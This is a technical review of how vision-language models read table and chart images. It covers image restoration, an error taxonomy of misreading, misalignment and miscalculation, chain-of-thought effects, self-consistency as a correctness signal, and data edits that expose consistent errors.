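| Strategy | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No restoration | 71.1 / 45.2 | 89.5 / 78.8 |
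| All five repair tools | 58.9 / 41.6 | 87.0 / 76.8 |
| A tool for each flaw the model notices | 71.2 / 46.8 | 90.9 / 81.6 |
| People choose tools, knowing the question | 76.9 / 50.8 | 91.4 / 84.8 |
| DocIntent | 75.7 / 48.4 | 91.2 / 84.8 |

Using all the restoration tools lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy by 12.2 points. Restoration software redraws the image, which can blur or distort legible characters. A tool that removes shadows can do this even if the photo has no shadow. Each tool works on the previous tool's output, so the damage builds up.

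Repairing every visible flaw also carries unnecessary risk, because a shadow over the bottom rows doesn't matter if the answer is at the top. Across the whole benchmark, people used an average of 1.55 tools per photo when they knew the question, compared with 2.35 when they tried to make the entire document readable. The choices they made knowing the question also led to slightly better answers.

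DocIntent's comparison step, which checks each repair, helped the weaker model more. DocIntent raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on tables by 4.6 points with this step and 0.4 points without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 1.7 points with the step and 1.3 without it.

#### How much of the gain comes from clearer images

DocIntent lets a model look at the table several times and write more before it answers, which might help even if the tools did nothing. Huang and colleagues tested the new instructions without the tools and found no general improvement, so the wording of the prompt does not explain DocIntent's gains. However, that test did not include the extra rounds of looking and comparing.

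One result suggests that these rounds matter. Qwen3.5-27B answered 83.2% of table questions correctly from photos it classified as readable. On the photos it repaired, its accuracy rose from 65.7% to 91.4%. Repairing a poor photo should at best make it as readable as a good one, so unless the repaired photos had easier questions, something besides image quality probably contributed. Running the same loop with tools that return the image unchanged would help test this.

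The models' classifications of photos as readable or not were informative but unreliable. Without any restoration, GPT-5.2 answered 78.7% of table questions correctly on photos it classified as readable and 50.4% on the others. It therefore got about one in five questions wrong on photos it would not have tried to restore.

The extra steps also make some models use many more tokens. On table questions, the average rose from 2,882 to 5,711 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 3,217 to 22,495 for GPT-5.2. On clean DocVQA documents, where there was little to repair, DocIntent lowered the two tested models' scores by 0.2 and 0.6 points.

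## Misreading, misalignment and miscalculation

Restoring a photo helps only if the answer went wrong because of the image. A model can also read every figure correctly and combine them wrongly, and the final answer may be the same. In the branch table, each of these errors turns 430 into 455:

| Error | Example in the branch table | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading: right cell, wrong characters | The model reads South's 31 returns as 37, so North seems to have fewer | Highlight the cell and ask what it contains |
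| Misalignment: value from the wrong cell | The model compares the 2025 returns, 41 and 52 | Ask for the cell at a named row and column, such as South's returns in 2024 |
| Miscalculation: right values, wrong result | The model reads 36 and 31 but picks the branch with more returns | Supply the correct figures as text and ask the original question |

A model has to read the cell to pass the second test, so a failure there points to misalignment only if the model has passed the first. The wrong value can also help distinguish misalignment from misreading. If the model gives South's 2024 returns as 52, it has probably used the wrong column, because 52 is in the table. If it gives 37, which is nowhere in the table, it has probably misread a digit. This is less reliable in a large table, where a misread number may match another cell by chance.

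To explain a flip, a tester would run the first two tests several times on both images. The third test needs no image, so the table's appearance can't affect its result. A model that often fails that test will also change its answers when the image stays the same.

Some existing tests identify cells by number instead of by name. Jiang and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct for the contents of the cell at a given row and column, and for the position of a given cell. It was right 37.5% and 38.6% of the time, respectively, though they don't report the prompting mode. When the same model transcribed tables into Markdown, its output scored 88.2 out of 100 for similarity to the original. The model could evidently read most of the text, so much of the difficulty may have been in counting rows and columns. A question about "South" doesn't require counting, so scores on numbered cells probably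 exaggerate how often a model would misplace a named one.

### An audit of 100 errors

Yang and colleagues took a random sample of 100 errors by GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B on TableVista and classified them by hand:

| Category | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Table understanding | 54% |
| of which spatial alignment | 32% |
| of which structure parsing | 22% |
| Reasoning and calculation | 29% |
| Visual perception | 12% |

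The three main categories account for 95% of the errors. Text recognition alone caused only 4%, and the team concludes that the challenge is keeping track of a table's structure rather than basic perception. With a sample of 100, the 95% intervals are roughly 44% to 63% for table understanding, 21% to 39% for reasoning and calculation, and 7% to 20% for visual perception.

The paper does not state which prompting mode produced these errors. It was probably chain of thought, because the two published examples include GPT-5.4's step-by-step reasoning, and nobody could tell from a bare answer of 455 which error had occurred. If so, the audit covers only the few errors that remain after written reasoning and is a poor guide to the drops between variants, which the team measured with direct output.

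The audit also covers all errors, not just flips. A question that a model gets wrong on all ten variants adds ten errors to the pool, while one it gets wrong only on the simulated photo adds one, so the sample over-represents questions that the model fails regardless of appearance.

### A misread digit and a missing word

One of the two published examples is the misread digit that changed GPT-5.4's answer from 22.9 to 16.3. The question asks which sex had the lower predicted probability in 1946 under high unemployment, and how far that group's figure had fallen since 1941. The relevant part of the table is:

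| Workers, high unemployment | 1941 | 1946 | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 31.5 | 15.2 | 16.3 |
| Women | 34.7 | 11.8 | 22.9 |

In the simulated photo, GPT-5.4 identified the right columns but read the women's 11.8 as 15.8, so it chose men. It could have caught the error by checking its reading against the other columns, because 34.7 minus 15.8 is 18.9, not the 22.9 printed in the women's row.

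Yang and colleagues suggest that the 15.2 directly above influenced the misreading. One example can't establish this, but a tester could replace 15.2 with a number such as 13.2, which would leave women with the lower figure, and see whether the model still reads 15.8.

The paper presents this case under the heading "Spatial Alignment Failures", although it states that row alignment "remains intact" and attributes the error to confusion between digits. By the definitions above, it is a misreading. If the audit labelled similar cases the same way, some of the 32% attributed to spatial alignment are reading errors. Visual perception would then account for between 12% and 44% of the sample, depending on how many cases were mislabelled. The audit is therefore weak evidence that models misplace cells more often than they misread them.

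The other example concerns the wording of the question, which is part of the image in every simulated photo. The question asked which sector had the largest fall in its foreign-controlled share, among sectors whose domestic-controlled share had risen by at least 10 percentage points. Two sectors met the condition:

| Sector | Domestic share | Foreign share |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-based | 44 → 56 | 56 → 44 |
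| Product-differentiated | 37 → 54 | 63 → 46 |

The foreign share fell by 12 points in the first sector and 17 in the second, so the correct answer is "Product-differentiated". GPT-5.4 gave that answer from the clean image. From the simulated photo, it read all eight figures correctly but named both sectors. Yang and colleagues attribute the error to the word "largest", which was in a degraded part of the image and never appears in the model's reasoning.

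None of the three tests would detect this error, because the model read the right cells and handled the figures consistently. A tester would have to ask it to transcribe the question. If the transcription included "largest", the model probably read the word and then ignored it.

The paper describes only one answer per image in each example. GPT-5.4 ran with its default sampling settings, so it might have answered correctly in some repeat runs on the same photo.

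### Other attempts to separate reading from reasoning

A different audit, by Jiang and colleagues, found mostly reasoning errors. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B images of tables with 1,495 questions from five datasets, and also tested it on 486 questions about coloured cells. They used a language model to classify the errors on the first set and fixed rules for those on the colour questions. The paper does not specify the prompting mode.

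The model made 405 errors, of which 83 concerned colour. Of the other 322, 62% came from faulty reasoning about correct evidence, 18% from misreading or overlooking table contents, and 8% from taking values from the wrong row, column or header. Misreading was about twice as common as misalignment, whereas TableVista's audit suggests the reverse.

The two audits used different models, tables and categories, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But they show that no single breakdown applies to table questions in general.

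Giving the model the correct values measures misreading more objectively, because nobody has to judge the cause of each error. When Jiang and colleagues did this on FinQA with two vision encoders, it removed about half of the errors with one encoder and a quarter with the other. Both setups used the same language model, so the share of errors that come from misreading the image depends heavily on the encoder. However, the supplied values also identify the relevant cells, so some of the gain may come from better selection rather than better reading.

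#### Bad readings in charts

Khanbayov and Kurban took a similar approach with charts. Besides the main question, they separately asked each model for the intermediate values needed to answer it. Averaged over three models with greedy decoding, the results were:

- At least one value was wrong for 80.4% of the charts.
- All values were right but the answer was wrong for 5.6%.
- All values and the answer were right for 12.8%.

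The first group includes many correct answers, so these figures are weaker evidence than they seem that nearly all failures are failures of reading. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, at least one intermediate value was wrong in about 81% of the cases where the final answer was wrong, and in 73% of the cases where it was right. Because reading errors were almost as common with right answers as with wrong ones, finding one does little to explain why an answer failed.

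One likely explanation is that some misreadings do not change the answer. If a model read South's 31 returns as 33, for example, South would still have fewer than North's 36. Another is that the separate questions may be unreliable, since a model could misreport a value that it had used correctly in the main answer. Khanbayov and Kurban acknowledge that they never validated these questions. The percentages for two of the three models also do not add up to 100, although the paper states that they do.

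Models often misread other kinds of images too and still answer correctly. In *Do You See Me* (2025), a benchmark of visual perception, researchers checked Claude 3.5 Sonnet's written reasoning by hand and found visual errors in 29.0% of the responses with correct final answers. Models should misread tables less often than charts, because a table prints its values. But any test that scores only final answers, including a count of flips, will miss misreadings that don't change the answer.

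### Written reasoning

Having a model write out its reasoning made far more difference on TableVista than any change of appearance. These are Yang and colleagues' averages over all ten variants, in per cent. The last two columns follow from them:

| Model | Direct output | Chain of thought | Errors removed | Possible all-correct rate, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 95.6 | 84 | 56 to 95.6 |
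| Qwen3.5-27B | 51.4 | 96.2 | 92 | 62 to 96.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 49.4 | 91.5 | 83 | 15 to 91.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 54.3 | 86.1 | 70 | 0 to 86.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43.8 | 86.0 | 75 | 0 to 86.0 |

The gains do not come from the prompt alone. Qwen3-VL-8B's two scores are for different versions of the model, and the team also turned on the built-in reasoning mode in models that had one.

Chain of thought also changed the ranking. Gemma-4-31B was 2.9 points ahead of Qwen3.5-27B with direct output and 10.1 points behind it with chain of thought.

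Each range runs from a low end, where the errors are spread over as many questions as possible, to a high end, where they all fall on the same questions. At the high end, GPT-5.4 would get 132 questions wrong on all ten variants, and no answer would go from right to wrong when the appearance changed.

The errors could also be concentrated in one variant. If all of GPT-5.4's roughly 1,320 wrong answers came from the simulated photos, accuracy would be 56% on those and perfect on the other nine variants. This split is unlikely, but the published results cannot rule it out because they include scores for each variant only for direct output.

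#### Does direct output mainly test calculation?

Yang and colleagues argue that direct output is limited less by perception than by having to fit several steps of computation into a single pass through the network. The size of the gains from written reasoning supports this. The image is the same in both modes, so when written reasoning corrects an answer, the visual tokens must usually have contained the necessary information. Accuracy with direct output also falls as the number of steps rises. GPT-5.4 correctly answered nearly all of the easy questions, which average 3.7 steps, but fewer than half of the hard ones, which average 6.9.

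But chain of thought may correct misalignment as well as miscalculation. Finding South's row and then the right "Returns" column are also steps, and a model that writes out its reasoning can look up one cell at a time. Masking irrelevant cells raised GPT-5.4's direct-output score by 11 points, which suggests that finding the right cells was part of the problem. However, some masks may also have made a comparison unnecessary.

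A direct test would be to give GPT-5.4 the labelled figures it needs as text and still ask for only the answer. If it scored about 72%, calculation would be the main obstacle. If it scored close to 95%, the main obstacle would be finding and reading the figures.

This argument matters less when comparing variants of the same table. The calculation is the same whether the table looks like a web page or a photo, so a fall in accuracy from one to the other needs another explanation. Direct output is a poor measure of how well a model reads tables, but it can still show that one image is harder to use than another.

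#### When written reasoning is not enough

Chain of thought helps much less when tables are dense and hard to read. For *WildTableBench*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 928 questions about 402 table screenshots, scans and photos from the web. They prompted models to reason step by step and used high reasoning effort where available. Gemini 3 Pro scored 67.9%, GPT-5.2 46.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 45.7%.

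Calculation does not seem to have been the main difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro scored 62.8% on questions about individual cells, which mostly involve transcribing or locating them, and 71.9% on numerical questions. GPT-5.2 scored 53.1% on cell questions and 45.8% on numerical ones. The comparison is rough because the questions differ between categories. Still, a model that fails on nearly half of the cell questions will often lack the right figures for a calculation. Accuracy also fell for cells further down or across the table, which is consistent with models losing track of the row or column.

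Long reasoning may weaken a model's use of the image. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) tested how well Qwen2.5-VL-7B could judge claims about general images at different points in its reasoning. Its score fell towards 0.5, the level of guessing, as the reasoning went on. A specially trained model stayed at about 0.9, so the decline is not inevitable. The paper did not focus on tables, but a similar decline with tables would make it harder for a model to detect a digit it misread at the start.

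### Helping models find the right cells

If misalignment causes many of the errors, showing a model where to look should help. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TableVision* on tables with multi-level headers, using software that recorded each cell's exact position as it drew the image. When they gave models the coordinates of the relevant cells, accuracy on complex tables improved significantly. They then trained a system to predict the coordinates before answering, and report an overall improvement of 12.3%.

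Coordinates are a useful addition to the three tests because they identify a cell without revealing its contents. But they also show which cells the question depends on, and working that out is part of the reasoning. Adding the coordinates of some irrelevant cells would help separate the effect of locating cells from the effect of knowing which ones matter.

Chen and colleagues argue that the number of cells to locate matters more than the depth of the reasoning. In their dataset, simple retrieval questions involve an average of 3.1 marked regions and multi-hop questions involve 17.1, while the number of written steps rises only from 4.3 to 4.5. These figures only partly support the argument, because one written step, such as adding up a column, can involve many cells and a long calculation.

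*InterTab*, the system from Li and colleagues that crops parts of the table while it reasons, needs no coordinates from outside. The team trained it in two stages:

1. They had another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, produce examples of step-by-step reasoning with crops. On complex tables its crops often missed the cell boundaries, so the team replaced them with the exact positions. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct then learned from about 21,700 of these examples.
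2. They used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and crops that overlapped the right cells, and to penalize excessive cropping.

For comparison, the team trained the same model on the same questions without crops. Both versions used chain of thought. Average accuracy over nine benchmarks was 68.9% without crops and 73.2% with them. The gain was 6.0 points on HiTab, whose tables have multi-level headers, but only 0.9 points on TabFact. The gain on a benchmark left out of the training data was 5.4 points.

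This is good evidence that a second look helps, and better evidence than a comparison with the untrained model would be. (The abstract gives the untrained model's score as 68.28%, but the results list 67.18% for it and 68.28% for InternVL3.5-8B.) Removing the reward for accurate crops lowered the average by 2.9 points, so accurate cropping matters.

However, the experiment does not separate misalignment from misreading. Cropping removes neighbouring columns, but it also gives the model new visual tokens for the characters. A tester could separate these effects by drawing a box around the chosen cells in the full image. If the box helped as much as cropping, the gain would come mainly from better alignment.

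*Cycle-of-Thought* (2026) also goes back to the image during reasoning, checking rows and columns each time it revises an answer. The paper attributes its improvement to these checks, not to the repeated revision. Likewise, if GPT-5.4 had revised its argument without looking again at the digit it misread, it would probably have arrived at 16.3 again.

InterTab's published results do not show whether cropping makes answers more consistent when a table's appearance changes. Its training images came from TABLET, which consists of screenshots and software renderings. Phone photos would be a harder test because the crops are upright rectangles, and in a tilted photo, a rectangle that contains the whole South row may also contain part of the North row.

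## When a model agrees with itself and is wrong

Suppose a model ignores the years in the branch table's headings and always uses the last "Returns" column, so it answers 455 on the web page, the spreadsheet and the phone photo. Its agreement rate is 100% and its flip rate is zero, even though the correct answer is 430.

A tester who has the correct answers would notice this at once, but a user who sees only the three matching answers may find them reassuring. Some researchers have based a method on the same intuition. They show a model several versions of an input and trust the answer if it stays the same.

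### The argument for trusting agreement

The argument runs as follows:

1. All variants of a table share one correct answer.
2. A model that reads the table properly gives that answer on every variant.
3. A model that misreads the table makes different errors on different variants, so its wrong answers seldom match.
4. An answer that stays the same on every variant is therefore probably correct.

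Variants of a table have the same correct answer by definition, so a model that gives different answers must have got at least one wrong. To infer from agreement that an answer is correct, we must also assume that errors differ from one variant to the next. This assumption fails for the model that uses the wrong "Returns" column, because its mistake comes from how it interprets headings, which doesn't depend on the font or the lighting.

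Text-only models often give the same wrong answer repeatedly. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared each model's most likely answer with 15 random samples for the same question. They called a wrong answer self-consistent if all 16 responses had the same meaning. They tested Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models, but self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. If this holds for newer models, agreement becomes a weaker check as models improve, because a growing share of their errors is self-consistent.

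Many of these errors are specific to one model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Asking a second model may therefore expose an error that showing the first model more pictures of the same table would not.

### How well agreement predicts correctness on charts

Khanbayov and Kurban built RENDEQ, the chart generator they used for their findings on plotting libraries, to measure how closely a model's agreement with itself corresponds to correctness. Each of three generated sets has 350 datasets, 50 for each of seven chart types: bar, grouped bar, stacked bar, line, scatter, pie and charts with a logarithmic axis. The questions ask for a value, a comparison, a highest or lowest item, the direction of a trend or a calculation. RENDEQ drew each dataset in eight styles, so each model answered questions about 8,400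 images.

Their main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen chart the model answered correctly has a higher agreement score than a randomly chosen chart it answered wrongly, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every correctly answered chart has a higher score than every wrongly answered one.

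For comparison, they also used the average log-probability the model gave to the tokens in its answer. The last two columns below follow from the paper's breakdown of accuracy by level of agreement.

| Model | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, token probability | Charts with eight matching answers | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.864 | 0.771 | 430 of 1,050 | 41 (9.5%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.858 | 0.867 | 381 of 1,050 | 53 (13.9%) |
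| InternVL2-8B | 0.907 | 0.875 | 284 of 1,050 | 22 (7.7%) |

Agreement was a better predictor than token probability for two models and about as good for the third. Even so, roughly one in ten unanimous answers was wrong.

The AUROC figures overstate how well agreement predicts correctness. The study counts a chart as correctly answered if the model got more than half of its eight images right. When the most common answer appears on four images or fewer, no answer can meet that standard, so low agreement means a wrong result almost by definition. Among charts where at least five of the eight answers agreed, the published counts give an AUROC of about 0.74 for both Qwen models and 0.77 for InternVL2-8B, so agreement is still informative there, but considerably less so. The definition also gives agreement an advantage over token probability, which has no built-in link to the result.

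The closest evidence on tables comes from models that received them as text. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, Voss (2026) gave models the same table as Markdown, HTML, JSON and CSV at a temperature of zero, and measured how many of the four answers matched the most common one. This agreement predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.735 (GPT-4o-mini) to 0.782 (GPT-4o) on WikiTableQuestions, and 0.776 (Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini) to 0.852 (DeepSeek-V3) on the harder TableBench. Accuracy was above 85% when all four answers matched and below 40% when fewer than three matched.

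On charts, agreement across eight styles predicted correctness better than agreement across eight random samples from one image, by 0.06 to 0.16 in AUROC. But on TableBench, Voss found that agreement across samples predicted correctness better than agreement across text formats for all three models tested both ways. For Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROC was 0.854 with five samples and 0.776 with four formats. The comparison isn't exact because the two methods can choose different final answers, but the results are still a reason not to assume that restyling a table would work better than asking the same question again.

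### Voting across images

A tester can also use the eight answers to choose a better one. Khanbayov and Kurban took the most common answer for words and the median for numbers, then did the same with eight random samples from a single image. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Model | One image | Vote over eight styles | Vote over eight samples of one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.4 | 70.1 | 64.4 |
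| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 57.1 | 62.6 | 56.3 |
| InternVL2-8B | 56.3 | 62.4 | 57.6 |

Voting across styles added 5.5 to 6.1 points, while voting across samples made little difference. When a model misreads a few styles, its answers to the others can outvote the errors. If it answers 430 on five pictures of the branch table and 455 on three, the vote corrects the three errors. Voting doesn't help the model that always uses the wrong "Returns" column. If a model answers 455 on five pictures and 430 on three, voting replaces three right answers with a wrong one.

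Combining answers from two images was less accurate than using one image. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy was 64.4% with one image, 62.2% with two, 68.2% with four and 70.1% with eight. The other two models show the same dip, although the paper states that accuracy rises steadily. The likely cause is that the answers are combined by taking their median, which for two numbers is their average. Answers of 430 and 455 would give 442.5, a figure that appears nowhere in the branch table. A vote on table lookups should take the most common answer, since the correct answer is an exact number from the table.

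### Training a model on its own majority answer

If the majority answer is usually better than a single answer, it seems reasonable to train the model to give it. Khanbayov and Kurban trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on its own majority answer over eight styles, without giving it the correct answers. They used 250 bar, grouped bar, stacked bar, line and scatter charts for training and held out 100 pie and log-axis charts for testing. They ran the experiment five times, three on one generated set with different random seeds and one on each of the other two sets.

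On the held-out charts, the model's answers became more consistent but less accurate after every run. Accuracy fell by 8.4 to 18.8 percentage points when the model answered from one image and by 10.4 to 27.2 points when its answer was chosen by a vote over eight images. On the chart types used for training, voted accuracy also fell in all five runs, by 3.6 to 21.2 points. Single-image accuracy on those types fell in three runs and rose by a point or less in the other two.

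Khanbayov and Kurban attribute this to training that rewards repetition, whether or not the repeated answer is right. Where the majority answer was already wrong, as it often was on scatter charts, the model learned to give the wrong answer more consistently. This explanation fits the rise in agreement, but it may not account for the whole loss. A model can also get worse at pie charts because it has been trained on 250 charts of other kinds. Training another copy on the correct answers to the same 250 charts would show how much of the loss comes from training on majority answers.

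The result doesn't rule out the method in general. Kaya and colleagues had reported gains on nine benchmarks from a similar procedure that used natural images and combined the model's outputs token by token. The chart experiment used one model and one training setup, and the size of the loss varied widely between runs.

### How much agreement is enough?

Agreement can guarantee a correct majority if the model's wrong answers are sufficiently varied. Let P(a) be the probability of answer a across all possible styles, a* the correct answer, and β the probability of the most common wrong answer. The wrong answers have a spread of L if no single one makes up more than 1/L of them:

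β ≤ [1 − P(a*)] / L

If the most common answer overall is wrong, its probability is β, which is at most 1/L because 1 − P(a*) is at most 1. An answer with a probability above 1/L must therefore be correct.

For example, a model might answer 430 on 40% of the variants and 455, 412 and 397 on 20% each. The errors are spread evenly over three alternatives, so L is 3 and the threshold is 33%. The 40% share exceeds the threshold, which guarantees that 430 is correct even though the model is wrong on 60% of the variants. For the model that always answers 455, L is 1 and the threshold is 100%, which no share can exceed.

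Nobody can calculate L without the correct answers, so Khanbayov and Kurban propose measuring it on generated charts and applying the threshold elsewhere. They estimated L for charts with non-numeric answers where the majority was wrong. The median was 1.33 for the two Qwen models and 1.50 for InternVL2-8B, which gives thresholds of 75% and 67%. In 27% to 31% of these cases, all the wrong answers were identical.

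A threshold based on the median L does not provide the guarantee, because many of the wrong majorities have a lower L and their agreement can exceed the threshold. A guarantee that covered every case would have to use the lowest L, which is 1, and no amount of agreement is enough at that value. The theorem is correct and explains when agreement fails, but it doesn't give a user a safe cut-off on these charts.

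The wording of the question also limits L. "Which branch had fewer returns in 2024?" has only one plausible wrong answer, North, so L is 1 for any model that names one of the two branches. Agreement is therefore weakest as evidence of correctness when the question is yes-or-no or offers two options.

### Changing the data instead of the style

Restyling can't expose an error that stays the same in every style, but changing the data sometimes can. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, edit the numbers behind a chart in a way that has a predictable effect on the correct answer. If they double every value, for example, an answer that reports one of those values should double too. They then compare the model's new answer with the one predicted from its first answer, without needing to know whether the first answer was right.

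Let a be the correct answer, e(a) the model's answer, and φ the effect of the edit on the correct answer. After the edit, the model answers e(φ(a)), while we would predict φ(e(a)) from its first answer. The test flags the model if the two differ. A change of style doesn't change the correct answer, so both expressions equal e(a) and the model always passes, however wrong e(a) is.

#### Why two numerical edits work together

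Some errors have the form "a becomes αa + β". The model multiplies every correct value by α, adds β, or does both. Two edits to the data expose different parts of this error:

| Edit | Model's new answer | Prediction from its first answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by c | αca + β | αca + cβ | β(1 − c) |
| Add δ | αa + αδ + β | αa + β + δ | δ(α − 1) |

Multiplying the data by a c other than 1 gives no difference only when β = 0, and adding a nonzero δ gives no difference only when α = 1. A model that passes both tests must have α = 1 and β = 0, so it reads the values correctly.

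The tester needs both edits, doubling the values and adding 100 to them, because each misses an error that the other catches. Suppose the correct answer is 430, but the model doubles every value and answers 860. When the tester doubles the data, the model answers 1,720, as predicted. When the tester adds 100 instead, the model answers 1,060 rather than the predicted 960. A model that adds 7 to every value answers 437. It answers 537 when the tester adds 100, as predicted, but 867 rather than the predicted 874 when the tester doubles the data.

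The proof assumes an exact comparison, but the chart test allows a 5% difference. Under that rule, 867 would count as a match for 874, and the model that adds 7 would pass both tests. A test on tables could avoid this problem by requiring exact numbers.

#### Why swapping two labels can fail

Suppose a model always confuses North with South. On a bar chart where North is tallest, it answers "South". The tester swaps the two labels, so the correct answer becomes South, and the model answers "North". The tester then checks whether the second answer matches the first with the labels swapped. It does, so the model passes even though both answers are wrong.

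Moving every label one place along a cycle breaks the symmetry. North becomes South, South becomes East, and so on until the last label becomes North. The correct answer on the edited chart is South, so the model answers "North". Its first answer was "South", which the relabeling turns into "East", so the test flags a mismatch.

With m labels, there are m! ways to match the labels a model reports to the real ones. Swapping two labels fails to distinguish 2(m − 2)! of these matchings from correct reading, and cycling all m labels fails to distinguish m. For six labels, that is 48 and 6 out of 720, including the correct matching. The two edits miss the same number with four labels, and the swap misses fewer with three.

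Khanbayov and Kurban applied both edits to 150 charts with six labels. The cycle flagged 66 charts (44.0%) and the swap flagged 8 (5.3%), six of which the cycle also flagged. The main text doesn't name the model. It also doesn't give the number of charts the model had misread, so 44.0% may not be the share of errors caught.

This eightfold difference matches the ratio of 48 to 6 only by coincidence, though the paper presents the match as meaningful. The swap misses 48 confusions and the cycle misses 6. If all 720 matchings were equally likely, the swap would catch 93% and the cycle 99%. Part of the real gap may arise simply because a swap changes only two of the six labels and often leaves the correct answer alone, while a cycle changes every label.

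#### Results on confident errors

The main benchmark, REND-EQUIV, pairs restyled and edited versions of the same charts. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered questions about 900 charts with greedy decoding. On 97 of them, its original answer was wrong even though at least 75% of its answers across eight styles agreed. The edits flagged these confident errors at very different rates:

| Edit | Confident errors tested | Flagged |
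|---|---|---|
| Multiply a series | 64 | 57 |
| Add a constant | 64 | 48 |
| Delete the highest item | 24 | 4 |
| Swap two labels | 31 | 2 |
| Change only the axis range | 97 | 13 |

Each chart had one to three edits, and the overall test flagged an answer if it failed more than half of them. The test caught 53.6% of the confident errors and wrongly flagged 14% of the correct answers. At the same false alarm rate, token probability caught 25.8% of the confident errors. The model answered about 627 charts correctly, so the test raised roughly 88 false alarms while catching 52 confident errors. It also caught some errors where the model agreed with itself less, but a user who rechecked every flagged answer would find that many were correct.

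It is uncertain how far the proof applies to real errors. Khanbayov and Kurban classified 200 wrong answers by hand and put 151 of them in the "αa + β" group. But any single wrong number fits that form. For example, 455 can be written as 430 + 25. To show that an error follows the formula, a tester would have to find the same α and β for several different values.

### A worked edit on the branch table

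The following example is an illustration, not a published result. Two imaginary models both answer 455 to the usual question on every variant. One uses the 2025 returns instead of the 2024 returns. The other uses the right column but always reads 31 as 37. The tester tries four edits:

| Edit to the branch table | Prediction from 455 | Wrong-column model | Misreading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double both branches' 2025 orders | 910 | 910, passes | 910, passes |
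| Add 100 to both branches' 2025 orders | 555 | 555, passes | 555, passes |
| Exchange the branches' 2024 returns | 430 | 455, flagged | 430, passes |
| Lower South's 2024 returns from 31 to 21 | 455 | 455, passes | 430, flagged |

Both models pass the two numerical edits that work so well together in the proof. They choose the wrong branch but read its orders correctly, so the answer changes as it should. Exchanging the 2024 returns reveals the wrong-column error because the correct branch changes and the model's choice does not. The exchange does not reveal the misread digit, because the 31 moves to North's row and the model misreads it there too. Replacing 31 with another number reveals that error.

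Edits for tables should therefore change the cells that determine which row or column to use, as well as the cell that contains the answer. To design these edits, a tester must understand both the data and the question. A tester who does can often compute the correct answer directly, and checking the model's answer against it is a simpler way to find the error. The edits are more useful when many questions lack reference answers, or when the tester wants to know which cells the model relied on.

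### Evidence from newer models and text tables

RENDEQ and REND-EQUIV consist of synthetic charts, and their main results come from three small open models from 2024 and early 2025. In a pilot on real charts, Khanbayov and Kurban had Gemini 2.5 Flash extract the data from 218 charts, redrew the charts, and doubled the values. GPT-4o's answers did not double on 47.5% of the charts, and Claude Sonnet 4's did not double on 22.0%. Those models are also old, and the pilot used only one edit.

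In *Chartographer*, a larger chart study, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, which gave a rationale with each answer. They redrew existing charts with the original data, then made ten versions of each with different data and calculated the new correct answers. On the hardest of three chart collections, GPT-5.4 scored 70.4% on the originals, 71.8% on the redrawn charts and 55.4% on those with new data. From the redrawn charts alone, the model would have seemed stable.

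Some of that drop may be because the new data made some questions harder, for instance by moving a peak to a month with no printed label. But when the commercial models had answered an original chart from this collection correctly, they repeated the old, now incorrect answer on 9.4% of the edited versions and gave a different wrong answer on another 32.7%. A model that had memorized a published chart would be expected to repeat the old answer, and it would also give the same answer in every style.

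Memory can interfere with reading tables too. In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) gave models football data as text, once with the real facts and once with altered ones, such as a different country for a club. They asked for an answer and a brief explanation, without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well on both versions when it only had to look up a value in one table. With the altered facts, its accuracy fell by 10.1 points on questions that required linking tables and by 18.9 points on questions that also involved dates, counts or comparisons. Its explanations often referred to real-world facts instead of the values supplied. The two drops amount to only 8 and 14 questions, so their exact size is uncertain.

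*FREB-TQA* tried a similar edit on text tables in 2024. Annotators changed one or two cells in each table, once so that the correct answer changed and once so that it stayed the same. On WikiTableQuestions, GPT-3.5 went from right to wrong or the reverse on 23.2% of questions when the correct answer changed, and on 8.8% when it didn't.

No published test seems to edit the data behind a table image and check whether a vision-language model's answer changes as it should. Testers could build one from benchmarks that store their tables as HTML, by rendering the original and edited tables in the same set of styles. A model that uses the wrong "Returns" column would give the same answer in every style but fail when testers swapped the 2024 returns.
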